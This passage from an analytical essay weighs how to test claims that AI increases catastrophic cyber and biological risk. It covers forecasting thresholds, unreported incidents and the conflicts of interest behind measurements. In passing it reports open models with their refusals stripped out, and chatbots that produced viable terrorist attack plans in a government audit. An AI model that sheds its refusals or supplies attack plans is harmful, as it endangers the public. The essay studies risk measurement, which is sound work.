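| Did it rise? | yes, for limited harm | no | yes, for interrupted services | probably for interrupted services, unclear for mass deaths |
| Could ordinary people get the means? | yes | no | yes | yes for computer attacks, doubtful for epidemics |
| Did defence seem to keep pace at the time? | no | no | no | no |
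| Did it keep pace in the end? | mostly | yes, so far | mostly, after years of damage | unknown |

Defence seemed to be losing in all four years, including the three in which states came through without collapse or mass deaths. We would therefore expect to see slow repair of software early on whether or not the change lasts, so seeing it in 2026 is weaker evidence of a lasting change than it looks.

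The answer "partly" for 1975 shows how measurements can mislead. The Livermore experiment tested only the design of a bomb, not the harder step of getting the material. AISI's simulated attacks and the laboratory trial with novices also leave out hard steps, so success in either is weak evidence by itself of how many people could harm a state.

As for the means, Casper says people have posted about 15,000 open models with their refusals removed online, and that modifying one costs a few thousand dollars at most. Most of these models are probably much weaker than the best ones. But someone asking the questions about computer attacks in 2000 would have given almost the same answers we do now, except that nobody then had run tests like AISI's. So far, this comparison supports "much as before" for computers, but it can't yet support either side for epidemics.

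### How tests fail

Choosing the threshold after the event ruins a test. Suppose a computer attack does $20 billion of damage and kills nobody. It would pass the Belfer Center's threshold and Sentinel's, but not the Forecasting Research Institute's, so believers could cite either of the lower thresholds and sceptics the higher one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown how to avoid this. It asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute didn't count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models. Such strictness matters because forecasters can't learn from their mistakes if the question changes after they answer it.

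Believers can also say "not yet" forever. A partial remedy is to calculate in advance how much each year without a major event should lower their estimate. An expert who gave the survey's median answers put the chance of a major event by 2050 at 62%. Without a new reason to keep it there, that expert should lower it to about 55% if none has happened by 2031, and to about 45% if none has happened by 2035.

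Unreported incidents could make either side look right. Companies pay ransoms quietly, and several Mexican agencies denied breaches that Gambit said it had found. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that incident reports required by the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 could become an invaluable source. These reports would help most with closed models, since a developer can't report what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

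Even a reported attack may take years to classify. The anthrax letters of 2001 strongly influenced President George W. Bush and his advisers, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, but the FBI did not conclude until 2008 that an American army scientist had sent them alone. A test that ends in 2029 should therefore allow a few more years to establish who carried out the attacks, and the two sides should agree in advance on who decides. Rees and Pinker left that until after the event, and neither fully believed the result.

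### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Many of the measurements come from companies that sell AI or security products. AI developers know the most about how criminals use their models, but War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) points out that developers also see the government as a customer and a regulator. They can gain from persuading the government that AI is vital to national security. Security companies gain more directly, because fear leads customers to buy protection.

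It isn't always clear which way people's interests bias them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes two interpretations of the alarm among AI developers. Either we should take it very seriously because they know the technology best, or they want an excuse to slow a spending race that nobody can win. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share offering that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette. The warning could be sincere or a boast, but companies also list risks in a prospectus so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned.

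People who reassure us have interests too. Lewis accuses companies and commentators of using stories of doom to win attention, and argues that rules based on them would stifle economies. But CSIS receives donations from technology companies, some of which would have to obey those rules. The writers in Breakthrough Journal admit that they have no special knowledge of AI and have spent much of their careers opposing environmental predictions of catastrophe. They would find it awkward to accept this one. Companies that distribute open-weight models have an obvious reason to play down the models' dangers.

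None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as a developer's report that its own safeguards failed, and to prefer measurements by people who don't sell AI or security software. One such measurement came from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. In November 2026 it reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security Newswire. But a viable plan isn't an attack, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much better the plans were than what a person could have written with a search engine.

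Even an independent trial therefore needs a good design. A developer could run a convincing trial of its own model if it published the method and cut-offs before starting, let outsiders grade the results, and promised to release them whatever they were.
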